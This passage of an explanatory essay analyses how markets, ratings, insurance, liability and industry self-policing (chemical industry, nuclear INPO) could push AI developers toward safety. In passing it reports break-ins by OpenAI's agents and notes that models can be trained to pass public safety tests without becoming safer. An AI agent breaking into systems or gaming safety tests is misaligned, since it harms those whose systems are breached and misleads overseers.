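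### When everyone gets the blame

In Tsoy's market, a company gains when its rivals have accidents. But it may lose from a rival's accident if customers can't tell which companies are careful, because customers will treat the accident as evidence about all of them. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare an industry's reputation to a shared fishery, which any one user can damage for the rest.

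Suppose ten developers are equally large, and a precaution would reduce one developer's risk of an accident by ten percentage points.

| | Public blames only the company responsible | Public blames the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Company responsible | Loses $100m | Loses $20m |
| Each of the nine others | Gains $5m | Loses $20m |
| Value of the precaution to the company taking it | $10m | $2m |
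| Value of the precaution to the nine others combined | −$4.5m | $18m |

The company responsible loses less when the public blames everyone, because customers who distrust the whole industry have no better company to go to. It would pay $5m for the precaution if it alone took the blame, but not if the other nine shared the blame. When blame is shared, however, the other nine would gain $18m if it took the precaution, so they have good reason to inspect and pressure it.

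The chemical industry provides the best evidence that such shared penalties exist. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King measured how 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies in a sample of 735 with chemical operations. They found that an accident hurt other companies more after Bhopal than before. It hurt them less once the industry had set up a self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, whose rules took effect from late 1989.

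Fading memories of Bhopal could explain some of the improvement. But Barnett and King also found signs that accidents at member companies did less damage to the rest of the industry, which fading memories alone would not explain.

Responsible Care did much less for the people living near the plants. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that King's other research found the program neither attracted the more responsible companies nor led its members to improve. In its early years, nobody outside the industry checked whether members followed the rules. The companies gave thousands of plant tours, and their trade association spent millions on advertising. An industry can therefore protect a shared reputation by reassuring the public, and if that works, each member has less reason to be careful.

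### Nuclear power's private inspectors

American nuclear companies responded to a shared threat by inspecting one another. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Barnett and King cite a study that found that shares in electric utilities in general fell. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter. The institute's founding chairman said that each company licensed to run a plant had become "a hostage of each other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, from that idea.

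INPO sends experienced plant operators to examine its members' plants and passes on what they learn. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member. The head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were "way more intrusive" than the commission's own. The US has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. That record isn't due to INPO alone, because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident and operators gained experience.

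So far, AI developers have often gained from each other's failures. Anthropic won users when people boycotted OpenAI, and Waymo expanded while Cruise's cars were off the road. A developer in that position has more reason to publicise a rival's failure than to help prevent it. A disaster could change this. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that a single large disaster could undermine public trust in AI and stall innovation.

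Even then, AI developers would find it harder to cooperate than the utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a company could show its neighbour how it ran a reactor without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same users and guard their methods. The utilities also ran similar reactors and could largely agree on how to run them well. Nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably behaves well, so an inspector would have less to check.

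INPO also had a regulator behind it. In 1987 the commission shut down Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but the company replaced its top managers only after the shutdown. In 2010 a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil. Its co-chairman said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. Drawing on his work on other industries, King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, to discipline their members.

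The newest nuclear companies may be a better guide to how AI developers would behave. Nine are taking part in a government programme to start up advanced reactors quickly, and many newcomers to the industry come from Silicon Valley. Camacho found that only one of the nine had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, which Sam Altman supports, hoped to join. An adviser to a third said it was too early to commit. These companies face the same public fear of nuclear accidents as the rest of the industry, but most of them have never built a reactor and have much less to lose than an established utility.

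AI's counterpart to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share research and information about threats. It has far less power over its members than INPO does. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue from the history of aviation and nuclear power that such groups can still be useful, because companies have expertise that governments lack.

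### Harm that no company could pay for

A company can't lose more than it is worth. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125bn of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16tn. OpenAI hoped to raise money in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.4tn, which is about eleven times the damage from Katrina but less than a tenth of the cost of the pandemic.

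In the decision rule, L therefore stops growing once it reaches the value of the company. Suppose a precaution costs $5bn and reduces the chance of a $16tn disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $16bn to society. But it would reduce the expected losses of a company worth $1.4tn by at most $1.4bn, even if the company were certain to get the blame, so the company would not pay for it. The company would also have no financial reason to care whether the disaster did $2tn or $16tn of harm, since either would bankrupt it.

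The public would also have trouble learning which companies are dangerous. Customers can judge a restaurant by its many past meals, but a catastrophe might happen only once. A developer with a 1% chance of causing one each year has an 82% chance of getting through twenty years without one, and a developer with a tenth of that annual risk has a 98% chance. Both would probably have clean records after twenty years, so the public couldn't tell from those records which was safer.

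The incentive to protect a reputation also depends on future business, which a catastrophe might end. Governments could ban the product, or the customers could be among the victims. This is the last-year problem that Klein and Leffler described. The people running the company would still have strong personal reasons, separate from market incentives, to avoid such a disaster.

### Near misses and public tests

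Customers and investors can react before a disaster happens. If a developer lost business whenever its model failed a public test or narrowly avoided causing serious harm, it would have a reason to be careful even if no disaster ever came. Near misses are more common than disasters, so people could learn from them which companies take the most risks. A near miss also leaves the company in business, so losing customers can still hurt it.

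Three Mile Island shows that this can happen. The accident killed nobody at the time, yet it changed how the public saw every nuclear plant in the country. Barnett and King quote the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber, who argue that people may accept a train crash that kills many but react strongly to a small accident in a technology they don't understand, because they take it as a warning of something worse. By that reasoning, people are likely to react strongly to near misses in AI.

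But the chemical industry also provides evidence against relying on near misses. Barnett and King left out 15 accidents that hurt nobody because they were too minor to affect even the responsible company's share price, though some may have come close to killing people. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents seem to have worried investors just as little, since the company still planned to raise money at a much higher valuation.

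A developer can train its model to pass a well-known public test without making the model safer in general. Private tests do little for a developer's reputation unless it publishes the results. Someone outside the developer therefore has to run the tests or check the results, and someone with power over the developer has to act on the findings.

### Safety ratings

Ratings are meant to help customers tell developers apart. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known example. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026, and a panel of seven experts graded them in six areas.

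| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar disaster. No company scored above D+ in this category. The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, received an overall D− or F.

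The ratings don't seem to have had a strong effect so far. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ in the half-year before the summer edition, but OpenAI's fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several companies published fuller safety plans, but they had legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, so the index may have had little influence on those plans.

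A more basic objection is that ratings reward companies for appearing safe. Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got their best or near-best grades in that area. A company could raise its score by publishing a policy that it doesn't follow. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute itself found that reassuring statements by executives at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match what their companies did.

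The institute also lists ways each company could improve its score "with relatively modest effort". Some are mostly paperwork, such as publishing a safety plan. Others would change who makes decisions. For example, the institute recommends that OpenAI end executives' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, which would make it harder to launch a model against the group's advice.

Sharing information also does more than make a company look careful, because it raises the chance that outsiders will discover a failure. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, goes further and argues that companies can't reliably fake the technical achievements needed to top a public safety ranking. But Arbel notes that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, so a company can present gains in capability as gains in safety. Secret tests that outsiders run and regularly change would be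 harder to game than a list of published policies.

Ratings that worked well would also reduce the danger of a shared reputation. Customers who could tell careful developers from careless ones would have less reason to blame them all for one developer's accident. Each developer would then gain more from its own care and less from policing the others.

### Public purchasing and prizes

Governments can reward safety by buying from careful companies. Arbel proposes that developers who lead on safety get priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Tax credits could encourage private buyers to choose careful companies too. Arbel points to American tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances and cars, which led manufacturers in Korea, Japan and elsewhere to redesign their products so that their customers could qualify.

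Safety doesn't always sell without such help. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet. Three years later Volvo began fitting a better belt as standard, let its competitors copy the design, and built a famous brand on safety. The two cases suggest that customers may reward safety once a company is known for it, but building that reputation can take longer than an AI developer thinks it has.

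Arbel also recommends prizes and public recognition. The US workplace-safety agency runs a voluntary programme whose members can fly a special flag. Their injury rates are about 50% below their industry averages, but the programme admits only workplaces that already have good safety records, so the figure is weak evidence of the flag's effect.

The main weakness of public purchasing is that it rewards whatever the government wants. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for being too restrictive. That contract was also small, worth less than 1% of OpenAI's annual revenue target. A government would have to buy far more, or influence what private companies buy, to change a large developer's plans by spending alone.

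### Insurance

An insurer charges a company for its risks before anything has gone wrong. This matters most when managers care little about losses that may be years away, because a careless company pays a higher premium now. Since the insurer will pay for the company's failures, it also has a reason to find out how careful the company is. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes how owners of commercial buildings put on new roofs to get better terms after premiums rose. Cyber insurers likewise charge companies less if they have good security, or refuse to cover those that don't.

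In the nuclear industry, insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. Devanney, a commentator who rates INPO far above the official regulator, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make nominally voluntary membership effectively mandatory.

AI is harder to insure because insurers have few past losses to learn from and can't easily see why a model fails. Tomei and colleagues also point out that many businesses build on the same few models. A fault in one model could lead thousands of policyholders to claim at once, whereas insurers normally count on most customers having no losses in a given year. A company also buys cover only for losses it would otherwise have to pay, so if the law lets it leave victims uncompensated, their losses won't affect its premium.

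### Liability

Liability law can make a company pay people who never did business with it. In the United States, anyone who carelessly causes physical harm is generally liable for it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) expect this to apply to AI developers. Courts tend to treat a failure to follow an industry's usual safety practices as evidence of carelessness. If the more cautious developers established a particular test as standard practice, the others would take a legal risk by skipping it.

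But lawsuits depend on victims knowing what caused the harm, and someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Most cases also settle before a court clarifies the law. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit damages they consider enormous, which weakens liability where the harm is greatest.

The law also has to decide whether the provider or the deployer is liable. In Tsoy's model, how a given liability is divided between them doesn't affect safety, because a provider that has to pay more charges its customers more. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, disagree because they assume that customers can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. Their example is a doctor who uses AI to help diagnose patients. If the doctor is liable, she has good reason to check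 the AI's answer, but the developer has little reason to improve it. If the developer is liable, the reverse is true. They conclude that the doctor should be liable only while her checking is essential, and the developer once the system is accurate enough to do without it.

Neither choice helps if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Friedman proposes that the other frontier developers then jointly pay the rest, with riskier ones paying more. This would deliberately create the kind of shared fate that led to INPO. Developers would have a financial reason to inspect each other and share safety techniques they might otherwise keep to themselves.

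American nuclear law already works in a similar way. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute to the bill through what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls retrospective premiums. These premiums and the operator's insurance total roughly $16bn, and the act caps the industry's liability at about that amount. Devanney credits this arrangement with pushing the companies to set up INPO.

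A developer might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay for part of any harm it caused. Friedman's main answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He acknowledges that this could bankrupt a company whose expertise was needed to contain the damage, and suggests that the law could allow exceptions.

Even a fund shared by five developers worth $1.4tn each could pay at most $7tn, less than half the estimated American cost of the pandemic. After a disaster, the developers could probably raise much less, because investors would value them less. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore recommend safety requirements that companies must meet before any harm occurs.
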